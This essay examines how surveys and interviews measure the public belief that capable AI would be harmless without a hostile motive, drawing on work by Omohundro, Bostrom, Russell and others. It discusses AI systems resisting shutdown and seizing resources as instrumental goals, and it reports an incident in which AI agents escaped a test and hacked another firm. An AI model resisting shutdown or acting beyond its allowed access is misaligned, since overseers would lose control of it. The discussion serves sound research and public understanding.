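# Measuring whether the public thinks capable machines would be harmless without a special motive

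## What the belief is and why a risk estimate does not reveal it

The harmless-by-default belief is that a capable machine without a special motive would not seriously harm people. A special motive is a reason to harm people, such as hatred or a wish to rule, that goes beyond the task the machine's makers or users gave it. The belief is only about what a machine would do without such a motive, so a person can hold it whether they expect hostile machines within a decade or never. Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the belief is true.

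Many of the special motives that people name are familiar from films. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador discussed some of the film versions in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. The main kinds are:

- Hatred of people, or resentment at serving them.
- Ambition, meaning a wish to dominate. LeCun and Zador thought that "power-hungry robots" were the AI risk that seemed to worry people most.
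- Consciousness or emotion. In *The Terminator* the defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and then starts a nuclear war. Consciousness is not itself a reason to harm anyone, but in stories like this one it is what makes the machine capable of having reasons.
- A survival drive, in the sense of a felt will to go on existing. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew to save itself.
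- A malicious maker or user. Here the malice belongs to a human being and the machine carries it out.

The survival drive is the hardest of these to classify because, according to one well-known argument, even a machine with no feelings would resist being switched off.

### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

That argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins with the belief he meant to refute: "One might imagine that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless." He illustrated the steps with the example of a chess-playing robot in a conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

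Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess cannot play if someone switches it off, so it rates any action that allows this very low and acts to prevent it. It also tries to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help it play, as they would help with almost any other goal. Its goal concerns only chess, so it gives no weight to the people who lose out as a result. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A well-designed chess robot could therefore be safe, but he claimed that a harmless goal is not enough to make it safe.

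He also said that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison was perhaps unlucky, since a listener could easily hear a special motive in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly complained in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the word "drive" suggests an inner tug that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people file their tax returns because trouble follows if they don't, and nobody would call that a drive.

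Bostrom put the argument into the form that later writers mostly use. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals across many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's reasoning, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

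An agent can have a reason to survive without a special motive to do so. Even if its designers give it no concern for its own existence, it will usually do more for a future goal if it still exists to act on it, so it has a reason to avoid destruction. It can have a reason to seek resources in the same way, even if its goal looks modest. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could finish them and then spend more resources checking the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant downside.

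Bostrom's example of the harm is a superintelligence (a machine far beyond human intelligence) whose sole final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources. Bostrom added that an agent with no easy way to gather resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and that rivals of similar strength complicate the agent's decision in ways nobody fully understood. In some situations, treating people well could also be the best way to get more decimals, but the agent would treat them well only while that remained true.

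In a 2016 article in Scientific American, Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, described a robot whose only instruction was to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its own off switch. Russell added that this incentive follows from having a purpose and is neither built in nor innate.

Writers who accept the argument often summarise it as a danger from indifference. Eden (2016) reported in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all the informed accounts he studied dismissed the hostile robot uprising as fantasy, and he complained that critics kept attacking film plots instead. His report defended the debate's legitimacy, so his count of informed accounts should carry limited weight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They hold that catastrophe requires neither consciousness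 nor hostility, but they also deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Whether one does depends on the system and the constraints around it.

### The argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Omohundro (2016) remarked in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, but that very smart people still argued loudly against it. Two of the best-known opponents, LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, begin their arguments with evolution.

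LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two occurred together in the history of violent primates. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems did not go through natural selection and so need not have one. LeCun and Zador also noted that among Asian elephants, which are intelligent too, females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight over mates. They took this to suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

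Pinker had made the same case earlier. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He expanded on this in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He said a designed mind could as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so altruistic that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

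Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, and he too warned against reading human passions into machines. He disagrees about what happens once a machine has a goal. If instrumental convergence holds, the shmoo and the pi calculator both have some reason to stay in existence and gather resources, even without testosterone. The evolutionary argument is a good answer to someone who fears an ambitious machine, but it does not address Omohundro's chess robot.

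Pinker went on to answer the side-effect version. He called self-refuting its stock examples, such as an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argued that these examples require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands its instructions. He considers balancing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions in context to be part of intelligence.

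Bostrom's paper offers a basis for answering the second half of this. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have all of that skill, and even understand what its makers intended, without that understanding influencing what it pursues. The main question is therefore whether the machines people actually build will be guided by their understanding of human intentions, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle.

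LeCun and Russell debated this point in a public online exchange about the Terminator article. Russell offered a toy decision problem in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He replied that the robot's reason for self-preservation ends when the coffee arrives, that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and that engineers can revise an objective when it causes trouble. He also thought that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it. Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot that is not omnipotent, and so is seldom its best plan.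 Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing social media platforms that maximised clicks.

Much of LeCun's case here rests on safeguards, and a person who thinks safeguards are needed is not quite saying that a machine without hostile motives is harmless. His claim that instrumental goals influence behaviour far more weakly than built-in ones does bear on the belief itself. His evidence was the lack of domination among orangutans, which is thin support for a general claim about machines. Alex Turner, a researcher who had been trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, thought both sides had missed the issue. He said in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, written under the name TurnTrout, that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to seek it.

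In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power is useful for many goals, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that machines will care very little about what they destroy.

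In 2021, Turner and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to help. They modelled an agent moving between a finite number of states, each with a reward attached, and defined the power of a state roughly as the value the agent could expect to achieve from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. They proved that moves which keep more options open tend to be optimal, in the sense that if the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Under most shuffles, therefore, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is far less than disempowering humanity. Second, the same reasoning implies that most agents would enter a closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, and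 stay there, provided that someone made the network large enough. Third, an agent acts on the rewards it has, so facts about shuffled rewards are little help in predicting its behaviour.

Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will misread their goals as badly as in the stock examples. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that such models can recognise the intended limits of an instruction, but weaker evidence of how they would act. Thorstad grants that a system seeking to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans.

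Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position between the camps. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

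Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney shows that a machine without a special motive is harmless. Thorstad's argument is about permanent catastrophe, and he accepts that systems will pursue wrong goals to some degree. A flooded town would be serious harm, and arguing that a machine could cause one takes far weaker premises than arguing that it could end human control. Someone could reasonably reject the harmless-by-default belief for accidents of that size and accept something like it for extinction.

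### Three other beliefs that sound similar

Someone who doubts that AI will seriously harm people may have reasons that have nothing to do with motives.

Someone can hold the harmless-by-default belief without thinking that AI is safe overall. LeCun and Zador, for example, were not worried about the machine's motives and dismissed an accidental takeover, yet they expected that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons and that it might disrupt much of the economy.

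Another is that AI will never be capable enough to matter, or not for a very long time. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of sceptical arguments compiled by two people who oppose them, reports that sceptics frequently object that superintelligent machines are hundreds or even thousands of years away. A person can believe this and have no opinion on what such a machine would do.

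The last is that people will always be able to control the machine or correct it in time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also record this, as the hope that systems will fail in small ways first and that engineers will learn from those failures. Someone who believes this may well agree that "a machine without hostile motives would not seriously harm people", but they would say the same of a machine with hostile motives, because they think somebody would switch off either one.

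One person can hold all of these views at once. In the *Popular Science* extract, Pinker says that intelligence does not bring a will to power, that the idea of artificial general intelligence is barely coherent, and that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". A survey that recorded only his low level of worry could not show which of these views explained it.

### Splitting a risk estimate into its parts

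Elementary probability makes the difficulty exact. Take a particular capable machine. A person's estimate of the chance that it seriously harms people breaks down as follows:

P(harm) = P(motive) × P(harm given motive) + P(no motive) × P(harm given no motive)

Here "motive" means any special motive of the kinds listed earlier, including malice in a maker or user. The harmless-by-default belief is about the last factor, P(harm given no motive). In its strict form, the belief is that this factor is zero. Surveys about how likely AI is to cause a disaster measure the left-hand side.

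Consider three imaginary respondents.

| Respondent | P(motive) | P(harm given motive) | P(harm given no motive) | P(harm) | Holds the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| B | 0% | any value | 5% | 5% | No |
| C | 80% | 50% | 0% | 40% | Yes |

A's overall risk estimate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05. B rules out a special motive, so the first product is zero whatever B thinks a hostile machine would do, and B's estimate is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. C's estimate is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.40. A and B give the same estimate but disagree about the belief, while A and C share the belief even though C's estimate is eight times as high. A person's level of worry therefore does not show whether they hold the belief.

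The difference would show if an engineer convinced all three that the machine had no special motive. A and C would lower their estimates to zero, but B would stay at 5% because B never thought the danger came from a special motive.

If a person thinks that a special motive makes harm at least as likely as it would otherwise be, their overall estimate, P(harm), is an upper limit on their P(harm given no motive). An answer of 5% leaves P(harm given no motive) anywhere from 0% to 5%, and an answer of 40% leaves it anywhere from 0% to 40%. Only an answer very close to zero determines it, and even then the person might have answered that way because they trust human control.

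How the formula sorts people depends on the cutoff for holding the belief and on whether the formula refers to a particular machine. A researcher who counted everyone below 10% as holding the belief would put B, at 5%, in the same group as A. If the formula covered all AI systems over several decades, somebody would almost certainly use one maliciously, and the part of the formula about machines without a motive would shrink close to zero.

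A survey would therefore need to collect two estimates from each respondent, the probability of harm if machines have a special motive and the probability if they don't. A and C give 50% for the first and 0% for the second. A respondent who trusts people to stay in control gives a low figure for both, so comparing the two answers would show that this respondent doesn't hold the belief.

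## What people say when asked for their reasons

Few surveys, if any, have collected both of those estimates. The nearest substitute is an open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words. Researchers then code the answers, which means sorting them into themes. This can distinguish people who give the same risk estimate for different reasons. If a researcher asked A and B why they put the chance of serious harm at only 5%, A might say that few machines would ever want to hurt anyone, while B might say that only accidents worry them.

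### Reasons for rejecting a warning about extinction

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from August 2023, comes closest to measuring the belief. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked whether they agreed with the statement and why. It coded the answers of the 342 people who disagreed, which it reports as 31.2% of the sample.

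One researcher coded the answers, and a second checked and recoded them. An answer could count under several themes. The coders considered only what a respondent wrote, not what it might imply, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

| Theme | What respondents said | Share of those who disagreed | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Other problems matter more | 36% | 11.2% |
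| Not extinction | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat at present | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| Control | People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Benefits | AI does good, or will | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Not capable | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Sci-fi | The fear comes from films and fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Not physical | AI has no body to do harm with | 0.6% | 0.2% |

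The last column multiplies each share by 31.2%. For "Not capable" this is 0.050 × 0.312 = 0.0156, or about 17 people.

One of those 17 stated the belief almost completely, saying that AIs were unlikely to have a reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". Omohundro and Bostrom would object to this inference, because the machines in their examples have reasons without feeling anything. Another respondent didn't see AI as a big problem because "I don't think that AI can have consciousness". That is probably the same belief, although the respondent didn't say whether consciousness would give a machine a motive or just make it more able.

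Other answers under "Not capable" are about ability. One respondent said that AI was not powerful enough to be "free-thinking enough to be dangerous". Another said that no computer was intelligent enough or even close to becoming sentient (able to feel). A coder can't tell whether the lack of intelligence or the lack of sentience reassured this person.

The belief also appears under other themes. One of the two people who mentioned that AI has no body also wrote, "I also don't understand why AI would want us to be extinct". Under "Control", a respondent dismissed the danger partly because AI "has no conscience". (The writer may have meant "consciousness", since the lack of a conscience would not normally be reassuring.) Another wrote, "It will only do as programed." This could mean that programmers stay in charge, or that a machine is safe because it has no wishes of its own. Omohundro's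 chess robot also does only what it is programmed to do, but he argues that it would be dangerous unless carefully designed.

The 1.6% therefore includes some people who did not express the belief and leaves out some who did. An even larger problem is that it counts only people who volunteered a reason of this kind. If coders recognised every expression of the belief and nothing else, then

share who volunteer the belief = share who hold it × share of holders who mention it

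The study gives no way to estimate how many people hold a belief without mentioning it. If one in ten people who held the belief mentioned it, a result of 1.6% would mean that about 16% of the sample held it. If one in fifty did, nearly 80% would hold it. The same uncertainty applies to the 2.7% who mentioned control, many of whom may also have had other reasons.

There are good reasons to think that many people do assume machines would be harmless without a special motive. The question was about global priorities, so a respondent could answer it fully by naming a bigger problem, and the statement named two. A person who takes it for granted that machines need a motive might never think to say so. Rethink Priorities also did not code the answers of people who agreed with the statement, were neutral or had no opinion, who made up more than two-thirds of the sample. Someone like respondent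 C, who expects hostile machines and thinks other machines harmless, would probably be among the people who agreed. But many of those who agreed only repeated that AI was risky, so coding their answers might not have revealed much.

Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards. People may also have several reasons, so answering the stated one would not change their minds. The respondent who mentioned emotion might find another objection if somebody explained how an unfeeling machine could have a reason to take over.

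The sample was not representative either. The median age of those who disagreed was 30, and 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half, so that theme might well be less common in the country as a whole. Rethink Priorities treated the age difference as exploratory and did not weight its figures to match the population.

### What worried people write

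Several larger studies from 2025 asked people to write about the dangers of AI, but most of the answers came from worried people, which makes the answers less useful than they look. Someone who writes that AI is dangerous because it might become conscious is saying that a machine with a special motive, or at least the capacity for one, could do harm. They could still hold any view about a machine without one. The view that such a machine would be harmless shows up when someone writes that AI is safe because it has no feelings. Unworried people are therefore the most useful to ask, but the big surveys mostly don't report their reasons.

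Pew Research Center (2025) put its question to half of a sample of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. People first rated the risks of AI for society, and those who chose either end of the scale then gave their main reason. Pew coded the reasons of 1,515 people who rated the risks as high or very high. Only 119 people in that half rated them as low or very low, and Pew considered this group too small to analyse.

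Among the 1,515 respondents, the most common theme was damage to human abilities and relationships, at 27%. Pew coded 11% as worried about people using AI for bad purposes, 9% about AI taking over and 8% about a lack of control over AI. Since 57% of adults rated the risks as high, the 9% is about 5% of all adults. That 9% includes anyone who mentioned a takeover, whether they imagined a machine that hates people or one that treats them as an obstacle to some other goal.

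Some people worry about AI without assuming a special motive for harm. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), the main report on the same survey, quotes a man in his sixties who expected AI to "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes". He blamed slow regulation and fast technology, and did not mention hostile machines or criminals.

In *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs reports answers to the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It sorted 4,565 answers with the help of AI, and its staff reviewed the result. The wording assumes that AI is unsafe in some way, and Civiqs left out the small group who replied that it was not. Even so, one respondent gave one of the clearest statements of the belief, calling the technology "benign" and saying it was "humans with bad intentions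 that are the problem". Like respondent C, this person was worried but attributed all of the danger to a special motive, in this case human malice.

Civiqs put 14% of the answers under malicious use and 8% under "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario". It describes people in the second group as fearing that AI will become sentient and act in its own interests. But one respondent it quotes thought AI might one day "work outside the parameters of its makers", which doesn't require sentience. Because the category includes both kinds of answer, the 8% doesn't measure how many people think a dangerous machine must be sentient.

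*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) analysed the fears and hopes of 330 people chosen to resemble the American population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and gave consciousness its own category. Fear of AI gaining consciousness came up 19 times, compared with 49 times for AI becoming uncontrollable and 66 for irresponsible use, for example by countries or businesses. Even if each of the 19 mentions came from a different person, that is less than 6% of the participants. Most people who fear losing control of AI apparently don't mention consciousness when they explain why, but they may still be assuming it.

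Pew's survey doesn't show whether people blame human beings or machines more often. People cited bad purposes (11%) more often than AI taking over (9%), but less often than concerns in Pew's combined category for human control of AI (17%). The order depends on whether people who worry about a lack of control are worried about the machine or about the people who ought to be regulating it, and Pew's category doesn't distinguish the two.

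The most common worries in these surveys are about harms that nobody intends. In the Civiqs survey, 21% of the answers were mainly about mistakes and false information. The public clearly thinks AI can cause problems without malice. But invented sources and lazy students are much less serious than the harm in the belief's definition. Someone can complain about both and still assume that a machine would do something terrible only if it wanted to hurt people.

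### What two-hour interviews found

Interviews can reveal assumptions that people would not think to write down. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports on 25 interviews with members of the American public. It comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people understand social issues so that advocates can explain them better. FrameWorks looks for "cultural models", the shared and mostly unspoken assumptions that people use to make sense of a subject.

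The FrameWorks Institute describes its method in a supplement. A marketing firm recruited people who differed in age, race, income, politics and other respects, and researchers interviewed each of them over Zoom for about two hours in October 2020. The researchers began with broad questions about technology and AI, then asked about two of three fields (policing, child welfare and health care). The interviewees largely directed the conversation.

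Afterwards the researchers looked for ways of talking that recurred across the interviews, and for steps that people left out of their reasoning because they took them for granted. When people reasoned in conflicting ways about the same issue, as they often did, the researchers judged which way of thinking was dominant by how often a person used it and how much that person's conclusions depended on it. The researchers met to compare their first findings, went back to the transcripts to settle differences, and checked the results against FrameWorks' earlier research. They usually reported an assumption only if it appeared in a large majority of the interviews.

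Conklin and colleagues concluded that people see technology as objective and think its makers mean well. Interviewees compared computers and phones to tools such as spoons and hammers, and assumed that good intentions lead to good results. They blamed any harm from AI on "bad actors" who misused it. In their introduction, Conklin and colleagues say people think AI could have bad consequences only if a designer or user chose to "be evil", a phrase they take from Google's old motto. This is very close to the harmless-by-default belief, with human malice as the special motive.

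Their own findings show that this summary is too strong. Interviewees also blamed harm on "glitches", and some recognised that a glitch in facial recognition or medical diagnosis could be fatal. A fatal glitch is serious harm without any special motive, so these people did not hold the belief in its strict form. They seem to have thought that AI would do no serious harm as long as it worked properly and nobody misused it. Omohundro's chess robot is not malfunctioning when it resists being switched off, so the idea would be just as foreign to them as to someone who held the strict belief.

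People in the interviews did not always find a machine's lack of feeling reassuring. When they talked about policing as detective work, or about diagnosis, they thought AI could be better than human judgement, which emotion can distort. But they saw the same lack of emotion as a drawback in looking after children or patients, because they thought a machine could not care. These judgements were about how well AI would do the job, not whether it would turn against people. Still, they make it risky to assume that people who consider AI unfeeling will also consider it harmless.

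Some interviewees also thought that AI would keep improving until it surpassed people. Conklin and colleagues say that stories of robots taking over rest on the idea that machines gain power through greater ability. The brief does not report whether interviewees also thought the robots had a motive. Robots were less prominent in people's minds than devices such as Alexa and Fitbit.

Conklin and colleagues' interviews focused on predictive algorithms, which use past data to forecast events, rather than on advanced AI. They wanted to know whether people understood how such programs can reproduce racism and other social injustices. A person who blames a biased police forecast on a glitch or a bad officer might reason differently about a machine that makes its own plans. The interviews also took place two years before ChatGPT was released, when few people had talked with a capable AI system.

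### How the methods compare

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic tried to combine the depth of an interview with the scale of a survey. It invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude also coded the answers.

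Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that about 11% of interviewees expressed no concern. That is nearly 9,000 people, compared with Pew's 119 unworried respondents. They tended either to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to feel confident that people would adapt and solve any problems. The first view sounds like the belief that AI is harmless by default, but the second is closer to a belief in human control, and the 11% includes both. Even people who compare AI to electricity may not think it harmless, since electricity can kill people without having a motive.

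Of all the interviewees, 13.0% were worried about malicious use and 6.7% about existential risk, which covers uncontrollable AI and human extinction. They were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. Anthropic acknowledges that both facts may have made the answers more positive. Anthropic also sells the product they were discussing, and some interviewees may have been reluctant to tell Claude that they feared it.

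| Study | Who answered | How the coders worked | Whose reasons are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 342 Americans who disagreed with the CAIS statement | Explicit content only, several themes allowed | People who agreed or had no opinion |
| Pew Research Center | 1,515 Americans who rated the risks as high | Several themes allowed | People who rated the risks as low or medium |
| Civiqs | 4,565 Americans who named a danger | AI and staff, one main theme each | People who saw no danger |
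| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | AI, several concerns allowed | People who do not use Claude |
| Conklin and colleagues | 25 Americans | Interpretation of whole interviews, including what people left unsaid | Nobody by design, but the sample is tiny |

Pew has by far the best sample for estimating what Americans think. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and weights the results to match the adult population. But a written answer to one question is short, and 16% of people who rated the risks as high gave no answer when Pew asked them why.

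The 25 interviews cannot show what percentage of the public holds an assumption. FrameWorks argues that 25 were enough because the last interviews revealed no new patterns of thinking, which researchers call saturation. That is a reasonable way to find out which assumptions exist, but not how common they are. Even if 20 of 25 randomly chosen people had shared an assumption, the margin of error would have been about 16 percentage points in either direction. The interviewees were not a random sample, and only one had no education beyond high school.

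The rules for coding answers can change a survey's results. One respondent in the Rethink Priorities study wrote that AI would be extremely unlikely to try to take over the world because it would need a physical presence to do so, and added that companies already control exactly what it does. Rethink Priorities counted this answer under both "Control" and "Not physical". Civiqs' rule would have allowed only one of these categories, so the results would have omitted the other reason.

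The harmless-by-default belief is particularly hard to code because it is often an unspoken step in an argument. Coders who record only what respondents say will miss it when it goes unstated. Inferring unstated beliefs may reveal it, but researchers who do this may also find what they expected. Conklin and colleagues first interviewed 11 researchers and advocates to decide what the public ought to understand, and then presented much of the public's thinking under headings such as "What people don't get". FrameWorks' team checks reduce the influence of any one researcher, but the whole team shared that starting point. The brief also quotes little more than single words from interviewees who blamed bad actors, so readers cannot easily judge the interpretation.

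A less direct approach is to ask people what they would compare AI to. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected Americans' metaphors for AI and grouped them partly by automatic sorting and partly by hand. About 8% described something like a robot that tries to think, with some references to the Terminator, while 7% described software that processes data. Others chose a child, a pet or a thief. People who choose software seem less likely to credit AI with motives than people who choose a thief. But the metaphors do not show what people expect a machine without motives to do. Someone may compare AI to software because they think it is harmless, or because they have seen software fail.

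## What population surveys ask and leave out

Surveys of the general public mostly use closed questions, which offer fixed answers. Everyone responds to the same words, including unworried people, who gave Pew too few reasons to analyse. But a closed question can reveal the belief that capable machines are harmless by default only if its wording distinguishes machines with a special motive from machines without one. No pollster appears to have asked about both in a large poll published by early October 2026, although a few came close to asking about one.

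### Worry and likelihood

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard non-human minds, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes three waves: 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in a supplement between May and July 2023.

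According to *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), respondents to the supplement said how far they agreed that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", and to "people in the USA" and "me personally". Some items specify "sentient" machines in the main survey but not in the supplement. The imaginary respondents A, B and C could all agree with these statements, A and C because they think a machine with a hostile motive may do harm, and B because B thinks accidents may happen.

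The supplement included a stronger statement, "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The institute put agreement at 48% in 2023. It counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and left out people who had no opinion, so the share of the whole sample may have been lower. The figure is now three years old, and even a current one would not measure what people think about motives. Someone like C, who expects hostile machines, could agree with the statement and still believe that capable machines would be harmless without a special motive.

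In June 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It published the results in 2019, with the questionnaire in *Appendix B*. GovAI asked people how likely various global risks were within ten years, and defined a global risk as one that could significantly affect at least a tenth of the world's population. The AI risk was that "intended or unintended consequences" of AI would do widespread damage to people, economies and nature. Of the 573 people who rated it, 28% put the chance at 60% or higher and another 28% put it below 20%.

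An answer of 70% could come from someone who expected terrorists to use AI or from someone who expected a badly tested machine to run out of control. Because GovAI put "intended" and "unintended" in one question, nobody can tell these respondents apart. GovAI also asked how bad the damage would be if the harm happened, and about 85% of respondents gave an answer, so ordinary people can evidently answer conditional questions. But this question assumed that the harm had already happened, so the answers don't show whether people expected harm if nobody intended it.

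More recent general questions have the same limitation. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,122 adult citizens whether the effects of AI on society would be positive or negative, and 32% chose one of the positive answers. A few days later, YouGov asked 1,128 people to choose up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction", and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. A person who leaves AI off such a list may just be more afraid of war. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't specify AI.

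Pollsters have done better at measuring other possible reasons for a low level of worry. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults in a poll for Yahoo how likely it was that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". According to Android Central (2025), 61% thought this somewhat or very likely. The AIMS supplement included the statement "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Pauketat and colleagues reversed the scores on that statement and averaged them with the extinction item and an item on the importance of AI safety to make an index of risk. The index doesn't show why people are calm, but the control item on its own could identify those who are calm because they trust human control.

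### Polls after the break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and AI companies called for a slowdown, so polls from that month cannot separate the effect of the hacking from the effect of these later events.

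General worry changed little. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September and found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. In March, before the disclosures, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by phone and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). When Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, the figure was 53% (Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*). Sampling error could probably account for both changes.

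People's ideas about why AI does harm could have changed a great deal in the same months. One person might have read about the break-in and decided that the agents wanted to be free. Another might have decided that software can break into a company while just trying to complete a test. Only the second person has given up something like the harmless-by-default belief, but both could give Quinnipiac the same answer.

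The September and October polls also asked about the worst outcomes:

- Politico's pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds as warning of "moderate risk", but that is roughly the total for all three answers.
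- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Just over half of these people were "very concerned".
- A poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

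The 73% and the 33% are compatible, because people can be somewhat concerned about a threat without considering it a high risk. Both figures reflect overall estimates of the threat. Such an estimate is informative about the belief that capable machines would be harmless without a special motive only when it is close to zero, and none of these scales separates "close to zero" from "low".

Reuters and Ipsos also asked about blame, and 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. They might have had misuse, a malfunction or a rebellion in mind.

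### Questions that name a cause

Some pollsters ask where the harm would come from. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News' report on the poll, shows that most Americans worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people", and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University found the same order. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm than about future AI threatening humans.

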